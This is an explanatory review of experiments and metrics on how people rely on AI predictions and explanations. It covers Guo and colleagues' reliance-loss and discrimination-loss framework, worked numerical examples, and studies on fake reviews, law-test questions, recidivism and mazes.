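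| | Prediction only | With highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in relative AI reliance was barely significant (p = 0.05), and the fall in relative self-reliance was not significant (p = 0.54). The researchers conclude that explanations helped people accept correct advice without making them more likely to accept wrong advice. They argue that relative self-reliance would also have fallen significantly if people had just become more willing to follow the AI.

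The published test result implies a 95% confidence interval for the change in relative self-reliance that runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5. Self-reliance may therefore have fallen by as much as AI reliance rose, which was 9 points. Each person judged only eight wrong predictions and got a little over half of the reviews right on their own, so an individual's self-reliance score typically depended on four or five answers.

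Participants without explanations kept their own answers about 70% of the time, whether the advice was right or wrong. They gave up 28.1% of their right answers when the advice was wrong and changed 29.6% of their wrong answers when it was right. In signal detection terms, their d′ was about 0.04, which means they could barely tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless take their self-reliance of 71.9% as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. With highlighted words, the two rates were 30.5% and 38.9%, for a d′ of about 0.23. This suggests some improvement, but the researchers tested the two rates separately and not the gap between them.

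People also made better use of the advice overall when they saw explanations. Their accuracy rose by 2.45 points between their first and final answers, while the accuracy of people without them fell by 1.56 points (p = 0.02 for the difference). Neither group did significantly better with the AI than alone, so neither met the researchers' definition of "appropriate reliance", which requires people and AI together to outperform both people alone and the AI alone.

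In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) also compared 274 participants' decisions before and after advice. They found no evidence that highlighted features, similar examples or a combination of the two improved any form of reliance over advice without explanations. Explanations that included examples seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret, but they were also associated with more reliance on incorrect recommendations, a result that initial agreement with the model can't explain.

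### What it costs to ask first

People who work through a case and commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may treat its advice differently from people who see it straight away. They know more about the case, which could help them spot a mistake, but they may also be attached to their own answer. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this anchoring partly explains why so few of their participants accepted correct advice.

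Several comparisons of the two designs fit this. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of radiology, participants who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was accurate. They also found its advice less useful and were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports that delaying the advice, or making it optional, can reduce over-reliance but raises the risk of under-reliance, with no overall change in performance. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier work in which people who saw the AI's answer first were faster and more confident, while experts who answered first used AI advice less, even when it was more accurate than they were.

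Most of this looks like a change in people's general willingness to accept advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a more encouraging experiment with trainee teachers. Judging for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation made participants less susceptible to misleading recommendations and had no detectable effect when the recommendations were good. But the results for good recommendations were also consistent with modest effects in either direction, so judging first may still have done some harm in those cases.

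A two-step experiment may therefore underestimate how often people will follow wrong advice from a product that shows its answer at once. Its scores apply more directly to jobs where people answer before seeing the AI's answer. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) includes answering first among several ways to organise medical work, but it was not the most accurate in any of the four settings studied. Showing the AI's answer at once worked best for electrocardiograms. In the other three settings, it worked best to hide the AI's opinion from the first clinician and call in a second whenever the AI disagreed with the first.

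Recording a first answer doesn't fully isolate the AI's influence either. People sometimes change their answers just because they are asked again, and the measures count this as following the AI if the new answer matches its prediction. This is more of a concern when people are close to guessing, as they were with the hotel reviews. Researchers could check how often people change their answers when the AI's prediction matched their first answer. If they do so almost as often as when it differed, the AI's advice is unlikely to be the main reason for the changes.

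Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues give two reasons. If the person keeps that answer, no one can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. If the person changes it, the researchers doubt that "reliance" is the right word for the change.

Some of the omitted cases are important for error detection, though. A shopper might think a genuine review is fake. The detector also labels it fake, and highlights the word "husband" as the reason. The shopper sees that this is a poor reason, rereads the review and decides that it is genuine. The explanation has helped the shopper detect a wrong prediction, as its designers hoped. The traditional measure counts this as a success, but neither of Schemmer and colleagues' measures does.

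Tasks with more than two possible answers create another gap in these measures. A birdwatcher looking at a rook might first call it a crow, then switch to the AI's answer, "raven". The birdwatcher has followed wrong advice, but the first answer was also wrong, so relative self-reliance excludes the case and the eight-row table groups it with cases where people never changed their minds. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used tasks with more than two options.

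Schemmer and colleagues also mention predicting participants' first answers with a model fitted to people who did the same task without AI. Participants could then see the advice at once, as they would in ordinary use. But the model would only estimate what each person would have answered alone, so someone whose views are unusual for the group would often seem to have followed the AI when they would have given the same answer without it.

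### How studies choose between the measures

Researchers haven't settled on a definition of reliance. Raees and Papangelis assign ten of the 22 studies they reviewed to the traditional view, ten to appropriateness and two to dominance. The table shows how many studies reported each measure, and gives both counts where the review has two.

| Measure | Studies out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 16 |
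| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 7 or 8 |
| Accuracy of final answers after initial disagreement | 5 |
| Improvement in accuracy due to the AI | 4 or 5 |
| Weight of advice, as in the apartment experiments | 1 |

Morrison and colleagues' experiment on identifying birds is the only study in the review's lists for both over-reliance and relative self-reliance, the two measures that gave conflicting results for groups A and B. Most of the others could have reported both. The review classifies 11 of the 13 studies that measured over-reliance as using a two-step or multi-step design in at least part of the work, so they should have had the participants' first answers, which are needed to calculate both measures.

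The figure of 13 also mixes definitions. The review counts Buçinca and colleagues' measure of over-reliance among the traditional ones, but according to Schemmer and colleagues, it is calculated from first answers, as theirs is. The review's own definitions also conflict. Its table of the eight combinations labels every accepted wrong prediction as traditional over-reliance, but the formula in its appendix counts only right first answers that people changed to wrong ones, as a share of all initial disagreements. For the 40 wrong predictions in the example, the table's definition gives 62.5% for group A and 50% for group B, while the formula gives 25% and 37.5%. The two definitions rank the groups in opposite orders, so a reader who sees only the word "over-reliance" can't tell which group did worse.

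A common definition would make studies easier to compare, but it wouldn't make their results agree. Schemmer and colleagues list two earlier experiments that tested highlighted features and scored people's accuracy on both correct and incorrect advice. Wang and Yin found that the highlighting helped, while Bansal and colleagues found that it did harm.

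## What an ideal user would have done

Suppose a shopper knows that a fake-review detector is right 90% of the time. The detector labels a review fake, and the shopper accepts the label because they see no reason to doubt it. The label turns out to be wrong. By the traditional definition, the shopper has over-relied on the detector, but accepting the label was the sensible choice given what the shopper knew.

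*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that using this definition means judging users by hindsight. It instead compares people with an ideal user who makes the best possible use of the same information. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) had already distinguished "outcome-graded" reliance, which is judged by whether the AI turned out to be right, from "strategy-graded" reliance, which is appropriate if people defer to the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would.

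Raees and Papangelis consider someone who always follows a very accurate system to be merely complying, even if they perform well. But Guo and colleagues hold that always following the system can be ideal if nothing indicates when it is likely to be wrong.

### A hundred cases

In an invented example, a person and a model each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
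|---|---|---|
| Person right alone | 54 | 16 |
| Person wrong alone | 24 | 6 |

Alone, the person scores 70% and the model 78%. They disagree on 40 questions. Someone who always follows the model accepts all 22 of its wrong answers and scores 78%.

Now suppose the person follows the model in half the disagreements, chosen at random. They accept 8 of the 16 wrong answers they would have avoided alone, plus the 6 on questions they would also have got wrong alone. The false acceptance rate falls from 100% to 64% (14 of 22). But they also reject 12 correct answers, so their accuracy falls to 74%. A perfect discriminator, who always knew whether they or the model was right, would score 94%.

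The person who follows the model half the time makes 26 mistakes, accepting 14 wrong answers and rejecting 12 correct ones. A researcher who sorted these mistakes by outcome would conclude that over-reliance was the bigger problem and might try to make the person more sceptical. If the person then rejected the model's answer in every disagreement, their accuracy would fall to 70%. Guo and colleagues see the same contradiction in published experiments. People with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they follow it too little, but most of their mistakes come from following it when it is wrong.

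### Separating how often from when

The perfect discriminator is an unfair standard, because no one can know which answer is right in every disagreement. An ideal user has only the clues each case provides. Suppose 20 of the disagreements concern short reviews, where the model is right 18 times, and 20 concern long ones, where it is right 6 times. The ideal user knows these odds, follows the model on the short reviews and trusts the person's own answer on the long ones. Adding the 54 cases where the person and the model agreed and were right gives 54 + 18 + 14 = 86 correct answers. The ideal user still accepts 8 of the model's 22 wrong answers, 2 on short reviews where they disagreed and 6 where they agreed.

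Guo and colleagues build their measures from five quantities:

- The **reliance level** is the probability that the final answer is the model's, given that the person's own answer was different. This is the same calculation as the switch fraction. The ideal user's reliance level here is 20 of 40, or 50%, which counts as the appropriate level. Over-reliance means a higher level than this, and under-reliance a lower one.
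- The **rational baseline**, *R₀*, is the score from always following the model or always following the person, whichever is better. Here it is 78%.
- The **rational benchmark**, *R*, is the ideal user's score, 86%.
- The **mis-reliant benchmark**, *Rᵐ*, is the best score an ideal user could get if forced to follow the model as often as a real person did. At a reliance level of 75%, the ideal user would follow the model on all 20 short reviews and 10 of the long ones, and score 82%.
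- **Behavioural performance**, *B*, is the real person's score.

The gap between *R* and *B* then splits into two losses, measured as multiples of what the ideal user gains over the baseline:

reliance loss = (*R* − *Rᵐ*) / (*R* − *R₀*)

discrimination loss = (*Rᵐ* − *B*) / (*R* − *R₀*)

Reliance loss measures how much worse a user's decisions are because the user follows the model too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss measures how much worse they are because the user follows it in the wrong cases. Discrimination loss is related to sensitivity in signal detection theory, but it weights each mistake by how serious its consequences are.

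| User | Wrong answers accepted | *B* | *Rᵐ* | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal user | 8 of 22 (36%) | 86% | 86% | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the model | 22 of 22 (100%) | 78% | 78% | 1 | 0 |
| Follows it in 75% of disagreements, at random | 18 of 22 (82%) | 76% | 82% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Follows it in 50% of disagreements, at random | 14 of 22 (64%) | 74% | 86% | 0 | 1.5 |

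When the losses add up to more than 1, the user did worse than the baseline. For the person who follows the model in half the disagreements, the whole loss comes from choosing the wrong half. There is no reliance loss, because the ideal user follows the model equally often.

If this person can't learn which reviews to trust the model on, they would gain 4 points by always following it, so they shouldn't necessarily keep following it half the time. Reliance loss measures how much a given reliance level would lower the performance of someone who was otherwise perfect, and the best level for a person who can't tell the cases apart may be very different. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, a change meant to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

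### A model that is much better than its users

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell real hotel reviews from ones that online workers had invented. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews. The model was a linear classifier, and the heatmaps highlighted the ten words with the largest weights in each review.

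| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Model alone | 87.0% |

Lai and Tan measured trust as the share of predictions people followed. Trust and accuracy both rose as people saw more information. People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones in all five conditions where Lai and Tan tested for this, but the difference was statistically significant in only two.

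Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the rational benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. People's own answers were close to guesses, which makes them nearly useless for correcting the model. Someone who guesses will contradict the model about half the time, whether the model is right or wrong, so the model is still right 87% of the time when they disagree. Even an ideal user who followed the model only as often as the participants did would have scored below someone who always followed it.

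This makes the study a poor test of whether explanations help people and models do better together. With such an accurate model, anything that makes people follow it more will usually raise their accuracy, whether or not they have understood anything. Lai and Tan found that people followed 73.4% of predictions when the heatmap highlighted random words, not far below the 78.7% for real heatmaps. People also followed the model more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy.

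Guo and colleagues also report that the accuracy statement led to a smaller discrimination loss than the heatmap, with a similar reliance loss. They suggest that the statement helped people see when the model was likely to be better than they were. But the statement was the same for every review, so it can't have helped people identify particular mistakes. At most, it could have led them to disagree with the model only on the reviews they felt surest about. The difference in accuracy was only 2.1 points, which could easily be due to chance with 1,600 judgements in each condition.

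### Choosing the wrong questions to trust

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) examines whether explanations lead to complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. It lists earlier studies in which explanations raised people's accuracy, including the apartment experiments. In each one, the AI alone would have been more accurate than the people it assisted. In one study of income prediction, for example, people alone scored 65%, people with AI 73% and the AI alone 75%.

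Their own experiments therefore used AI systems that were about as accurate as the participants. One set of 20 four-option questions came from a preparation book for the American law school admission test. In advance trials, people got 67% right and the AI got 65%. About 100 people in each condition answered the questions, and all but an unaided group saw the AI's answer and confidence straight away. Some also saw a short argument for the AI's answer, or one for each of its two most likely answers. People in an adaptive condition saw the second argument only when the AI was unsure.

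A researcher wrote the arguments. For correct options, they condensed the book's explanation to at most two sentences. For wrong options, they made up a supporting argument in the same tone, so people who saw only the argument for a wrong answer read one designed to sound as good as those for correct answers.

People were 20.1% more accurate, in relative terms, when they saw just the AI's answer and confidence than when they worked without AI, and they were more accurate than the AI itself. None of the arguments raised their accuracy significantly further. An argument for only the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people accept the AI's answers whether or not they were correct, and called this over-reliance.

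Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI more often than the ideal user would have. But the mis-reliant benchmark was very close to the rational benchmark in every condition, so this excess lowered performance only slightly. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. They recommend explanations that help people tell which answers to trust, rather than attempts to change how much people trust the AI overall.

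Both readings fit the data. Explanations may well have made people more willing to accept any answer. But because people and the AI were about equally accurate, the AI was right in about as many disagreements as the person. Someone who followed it more often, without getting better at choosing when to follow it, would gain about as many correct answers as they lost. Over-reliance therefore did little to reduce accuracy partly because of the questions the researchers chose, and it could reduce accuracy much more with an AI that was worse than its users.

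Reliance loss also tends to be small when people's reliance is close to the appropriate level. An ideal user who has to follow the AI slightly too often will do so on the questions where it matters least. Real people may not choose their extra acceptances so carefully, and the resulting mistakes count as discrimination loss in this framework. Explanations may therefore have done harm by making people accept more, even when reliance loss is small.

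### Probabilities and yes-or-no answers

The answer format can also change how much people seem to rely on a model. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked 531 people to predict whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be re-arrested within three years. After 14 practice cases with feedback, each person judged 25 offenders with help from a model that was right about 66% of the time. Half saw its risk estimate at once, and the rest used a two-step design. Everyone gave both a probability of re-arrest and a yes-or-no prediction.

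The yes-or-no predictions were almost the same in both groups. People who saw the model's estimate at once were right 57.4% of the time and people who answered first 57.6%, and both groups disagreed with the model on 34.6% of cases. But the probabilities from people who answered first ended up closer to the model's estimate, at 13.3 percentage points away on average, compared with 16.1 for people who saw it at once. If the model's number had acted as an anchor, the people who saw it at once should have been closer.

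People who answered first also moved their probabilities an average of 37% of the way towards the model's, but changed only 10.2% of their yes-or-no answers. One reason is that they didn't convert probabilities into yes-or-no answers consistently. They predicted re-arrest for about a quarter of the offenders they had given less than a 50% chance of being re-arrested.

In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought people closer to the ideal rate of following the model without helping them choose when to follow it. Comparing only accuracy would not have separated the two losses.

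Guo and colleagues also conclude that people are better at giving probabilities than yes-or-no answers, but this comparison is less convincing. They scored each answer as 1 − (answer − outcome)², with re-arrest counted as 1 and no re-arrest as 0. For yes-or-no answers, the average score is the accuracy, about 0.58. Someone who gave every offender a 50% chance would score 0.75 without knowing anything about them. Comparing people's scores with and without the model gives better evidence. The model raised their scores for probabilities but made little difference to their scores for yes-or-no answers.

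### How much the ideal user should know

To calculate the rational benchmark, a researcher needs the odds that the model is right in each kind of case. These odds are easy to estimate when cases fall into a few large groups, like the short and long reviews. But if every case is unique, the data contain only one outcome for each, and an ideal user who learned the odds from these data would know every answer in advance. In the invented example, the benchmark would rise from 86% to 94%, the score of the perfect discriminator. The benchmark would then depend on the hindsight that Guo and colleagues wanted to remove from the definition of reliance.

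To deal with this, they calculate two bounds. The upper bound leaves the overfitting uncorrected. For the lower bound, they group similar cases, estimate the odds within each group, and check that the estimates also hold for data they set aside. The main results for all three experiments use the upper bound, and they report in an appendix that the conclusions also hold with grouped cases. This supports the general pattern, but with only 20 law-test questions, each group would contain very few, so the exact size of the discrimination loss is uncertain.

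The framework also requires the answer that each person would have given without the model. Participants in Lai and Tan's study and in Bansal and colleagues' study saw the model's predictions from the start, so Guo and colleagues estimated the missing answers from how people generally responded to each case. The ideal user can choose only between the person's answer and the model's, but a real person answering a law-test question with four options might see that both are wrong and pick a third. Guo and colleagues say the framework would need extending for tasks such as estimating a price, where people often settle on a figure between their own and the model's.

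### What a mistake costs

Every score in the framework depends on a payoff scale. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for getting wet, 50 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day, and none otherwise. On this scale, taking the umbrella is the right decision whenever the chance of rain is above one in three. If the chance is 40%, the person should take it even though it probably won't rain.

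In the 100-case example, always following the model beats following it in half the disagreements if all mistakes are equally bad, because it means accepting 8 more wrong answers but rejecting 12 fewer correct ones. If accepting a wrong answer is more than 1.5 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the ranking reverses, and the person with the lower false acceptance rate also has the better strategy. Researchers who don't know how to weigh the two mistakes can repeat the analysis over a range of payoff scales and report the worst case, as Guo and colleagues proposed in 2025. This shows which conclusions hold across the range, but not which weights are right.

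Accuracy can be a particularly poor payoff scale for decisions about people. Fogliato and colleagues found that Pennsylvania judges jailed 68% of those convicted of drug felonies but only 21% of those convicted of drug misdemeanours, although their re-arrest rates were almost the same (47% and 45%). The judges were weighing the seriousness of the crime as well as the risk. Someone who departs from a risk model for that reason may score lower on accuracy without having made a mistake. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022) also point out that claims of over-reliance and under-reliance depend on how researchers define the true answer. An arrest record, for instance, can miss crimes the police never discovered.

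Some people will care about accepted errors even if users have made the best decisions they could. A hospital regulator might limit how many of a model's missed tumours get past the radiologist, regardless of average accuracy. The false acceptance rate measures this directly, and an ideal user could still exceed the limit. The regulator would then have to require a better model or an additional check, since training users to judge when to follow the model wouldn't be enough. Bansal and colleagues have a related worry about decisions that a human must make for moral or legal reasons. They find it ethically troubling to keep a doctor in that role if explanations only make the doctor more compliant.

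### Whether an explanation had anything to add

Later work from the same group, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025), proves that an explanation can't improve an ideal user's decisions if that user already has the case and the prediction. Software computes the explanation from these two things, so the explanation can't add information about the true answer. Anyone who expects an explanation to help must therefore assume that people don't use all the information in the case.

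The proof assumes that the ideal user already knows how cases, predictions and true answers are related, but real users have to learn this. An explanation showing that a model recognises wolves by the snow behind them might teach users something general about when the model fails.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three values that researchers can compare:

- The **theoretic value** is how much an ideal user gains from seeing the details of each case, compared with knowing only how common each answer is. If it is small, the task leaves little room for any explanation to help.
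- The **human-complementary value** is how much of the information in the case people's own decisions don't already reflect.
- The **behavioural value** is the difference an explanation makes to people's actual scores in a randomised experiment.

In Lai and Tan's study, people who worked without explanations used only about a fifth of the available information, so they had plenty of room to improve. Heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 points over showing the prediction alone, and similar reviews raised it by 8. Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations, asking people whether book and beer reviews were positive. Those explanations contained almost nothing that people hadn't already used, and changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say their method would have predicted this result before the experiment.

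However, heatmaps that highlighted random words, and so contained no useful information about the reviews, also raised accuracy in the hotel study, by 7 points. The improvement probably came from people following an accurate model more often. A positive behavioural value therefore doesn't show that an explanation gave people useful information. Comparing it with random explanations is an easy way to check.

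The practical advice is to test people without explanations first, find out what they miss, and then choose explanations that supply it. Guo, Wu and colleagues tried this with a version of SHAP that shows how each feature contributes information missing from people's own decisions. Compared with working without AI, people in their experiment reduced their errors more when they had both this version and ordinary SHAP than when they had ordinary SHAP alone. *ComplLLM* (2026) extends the idea to text by training language models to point out useful signals that decision-makers have overlooked.

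## What users know and what they can check

An explanation describes the model, so users also need to know something about the world to tell whether a prediction is wrong. If a fake-review detector highlights the word "husband", shoppers learn that the detector reacted to that word. To conclude that its prediction is wrong, they also have to know that many genuine reviewers mention a husband, or find out in some other way whether the review is genuine.

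### Three things a person can understand

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, went through 32 papers that tested explanations on people. They found that the behavioural measures all concern one of three things:

- The **task decision boundary**, *f*, gives the true answer for every case. Researchers test people's grasp of it by the accuracy of their final decisions.
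- The **model decision boundary**, *g*, gives the model's output for every case. Forward simulation tests this.
- **Model error**, *z*, is 1 where *f* and *g* differ and 0 where they agree. Researchers test it by whether people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

They then prove two results about people who have no knowledge or beliefs about the task, right or wrong, which they call "intuitions". An explanation can help such people predict the model's output. But once these people have seen the output, the explanation can't help them find the true answer or recognise an error.

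Like Guo and colleagues' proof about the ideal user, the second proof assumes that the explanation adds no information about the true answer. It also assumes that the model already gives the best prediction it can. Someone who knows nothing about the task therefore has no grounds for rejecting one prediction rather than another, so they do best by accepting them all and can't outperform the model.

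The paper's example is an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model labels articles containing that string as sport. But the alien doesn't know whether basketball is a sport, so it can't tell when the model has labeled an article wrongly.

Guo and colleagues' ideal user is at the opposite extreme and already extracts all the information the case contains. Together, the two proofs don't rule out explanations helping people between these extremes, who know something relevant but haven't applied it, or who can learn something new.

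Chen, Feng and colleagues describe two kinds of knowledge that an explanation can bring to mind. The first is about relevance, as when a judge sees that a model has used a defendant's race to predict reoffending. The second is about mechanism, as when a model treats more education as a sign that someone will reoffend. Both kinds can mislead people. In one set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a good reason to call a review fake, even though it looks like an odd one. The fake reviews were all about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to name the city and leave out details such as the street. A shopper who rejected the model's prediction because the reason looked silly would often have been wrong.

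### Hiding what the features mean

Chen, Feng and colleagues tested what happens without such knowledge by asking 242 people whether invented individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Each of the eight profiles gave only education and age, along with a prediction and the feature that supposedly mattered most. For 106 participants, the researchers replaced the feature names with "feature A" and "feature B". The profiles paired a master's degree with an age of 23 to 26, or a middle-school education with an age of 46 to 49, so one feature always suggested a higher income and the other a lower one.

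The first hypothesis was that people agree with a model more when they have no intuitions to judge it by. The anonymised group agreed with 70.64% of predictions and the ordinary group with 54.32% (p < 0.001).

The other hypotheses were about people who do have intuitions. Before the task, 70 of the 136 people in the ordinary group said that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. The researchers expected them to agree most when the explanation and prediction fitted these beliefs. Their agreement rates were:

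| | Explanation highlights education | Explanation highlights age |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fits the person's education | 90.71% | 83.57% |
| Prediction goes against it | 22.14% | 25.00% |

The predictions in the top row are the same in both columns, so the 7-point difference (p = 0.017) must come from the explanations. The much larger gaps between the rows also matched the hypotheses, but Chen, Feng and colleagues point out that these gaps are weak evidence about the effect of explanations. People who ignored the highlighting would still have disagreed with predictions that contradicted their own view. Participants seem to have mostly ignored it, since they agreed with 84% of the predictions in the top right-hand cell, where the explanation implied that young people earn more.

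The result for the first hypothesis also depends on the mix of predictions. Half of them went against education, so people who knew what the features were had many predictions to disagree with. The 70 people in the table agreed with about 87% of the predictions that fitted education and 24% of the rest, so their knowledge made them selective rather than generally sceptical. If fewer than roughly a quarter of the predictions had gone against education, these people would have agreed with the model more often than the anonymised group did.

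The researchers made up the profiles and the predictions, so there were no true incomes to check the predictions against. The experiment shows that people's beliefs largely determine which predictions they reject, but it can't show whether the rejected predictions were wrong. The researchers also say that the results don't directly test the theorems.

### How people find a reason to disagree

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how people use their own knowledge when working with an AI. They asked 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, to judge either people's incomes or their professions from short biographies. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again while thinking aloud, with an AI that was wrong about six of them. For half the cases, they saw LIME's feature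 scores. For the other half, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, each shown with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

Participants overrode the AI for three main reasons. Some had a strong opinion of their own, like the one who knew that truck drivers hauling private goods earn good money. Some disagreed with the reasons in the explanation, and some saw signs that the AI was unreliable on that kind of case. Participants with a weak opinion tended to look for a fault in the explanation and follow the AI if they found none.

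| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With feature scores | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Feature scores made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, but similar cases did not. The researchers call these figures exploratory because the sample was so small, but their counts suggest that similar cases had the advantage because they showed people the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, participants got the answer right 20 times out of 23 if it had also misjudged both similar cases, but only 9 times out of 33 if it had judged both correctly. The AI never misjudged both similar cases when its own prediction was right, so two visible mistakes always meant that the prediction was wrong.

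The alien has no such warning, because the true answers came from the world and not from the model. The warning also means the two groups of cases differed in more than explanation style. Feature scores might have done better if they too had come with a record of the model's mistakes. Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest something similar, such as telling people how often the model is right when "Chicago" is an important feature.

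### Making an answer easier to check

People who don't know an answer may still be able to recognise a correct one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the prediction. Their claim is about single decisions, and their standard for improvement is complementary performance.

In the main example, an AI predicts that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit, and draws the path. Finding a path may take a long search, but a user can check the drawn one just by following it. Many problems in computer science have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check.

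Highlighted text can also let readers check an AI's answer. If an AI says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that gives his place of birth, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. But when an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the rest of the review may still call the film terrible. To find out, the reader has to read the whole review, which is the job the AI was supposed to help with.

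Feature explanations can occasionally expose a blatant error, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why these explanations seldom help. A model can be wrong for reasons that look sensible, as with the film review. It can also be right for bad reasons, and a user who spots them may reject a correct answer.

Small changes to the question can make the same explanation useless. If the AI must pick the closest of three exits, a path to the one it chose doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld expect people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. Even in the original maze, people can use the drawn path to confirm a correct answer but not to prove an answer wrong, since another path may exist even if the drawn one runs through a wall.

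On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. If an AI guessed "Ulm" from memory and looked up the sentence afterwards, the quotation would have played no part in producing the answer, but the reader could still use it to check the answer. A full list of a large model's weights would be faithful, but nobody could use it to check an answer.

Fok and Weld support their claim with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five of them, and all five showed complementary performance. None of the other 24 clearly showed that explanations produced it. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results had come out, and whether an explanation "enables verification" is partly a matter of judgement. They judge that the arguments Bansal and colleagues attached to law-test questions did not, but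 in Cohen and colleagues' later study, written explanations helped people recover from wrong answers on the same kind of question. A fairer test would classify each explanation before the main experiment, for instance by timing a separate group of people as they check answers with it.

### The effort of checking

Even when people can check an answer, they may not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat this as a decision in which people weigh effort against benefits. Accepting a prediction takes no effort but risks a mistake. If checking the explanation is about as much work as doing the task alone, the explanation shouldn't change what people do. It should help most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

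Across five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured how often people accepted wrong suggestions.

The highlighted path made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people could easily solve themselves, and no clear difference in mazes of 25 by 25. In mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall than people who saw only the suggestion. Since most suggestions were correct, people who had only become more suspicious would probably have become less accurate.

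The researchers then varied how hard the explanation was to check. When they wrote the path out in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong suggestions than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. When they coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw that version, with about three wrong suggestions each, but the result shows that people don't inevitably accept errors.

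In 50-by-50 mazes, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. A study that pays a flat fee may therefore find that an explanation doesn't help, even though participants could have used it if they had thought it worth the effort.

The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because a path through a wall always meant that the suggestion was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that most highlights give users much less information, and that they don't know how far their results apply to those highlights. Some evidence suggests that easier checking also helps with text. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports that people judged a language model's reasoning more accurately, and found its errors more easily, in interactive formats than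 in plain text.

### Checking answers against a source

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 participants judged facts, such as where a study took place, that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. To check them, one group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw only an explanation by a language model that had read the article. The acceptance rates in the last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

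| What people could consult | Time per correct judgement | Judgement accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| Explanation only | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people given only the explanation accepted far more wrong answers. Irons and colleagues conclude that explanations encouraged inappropriate reliance.

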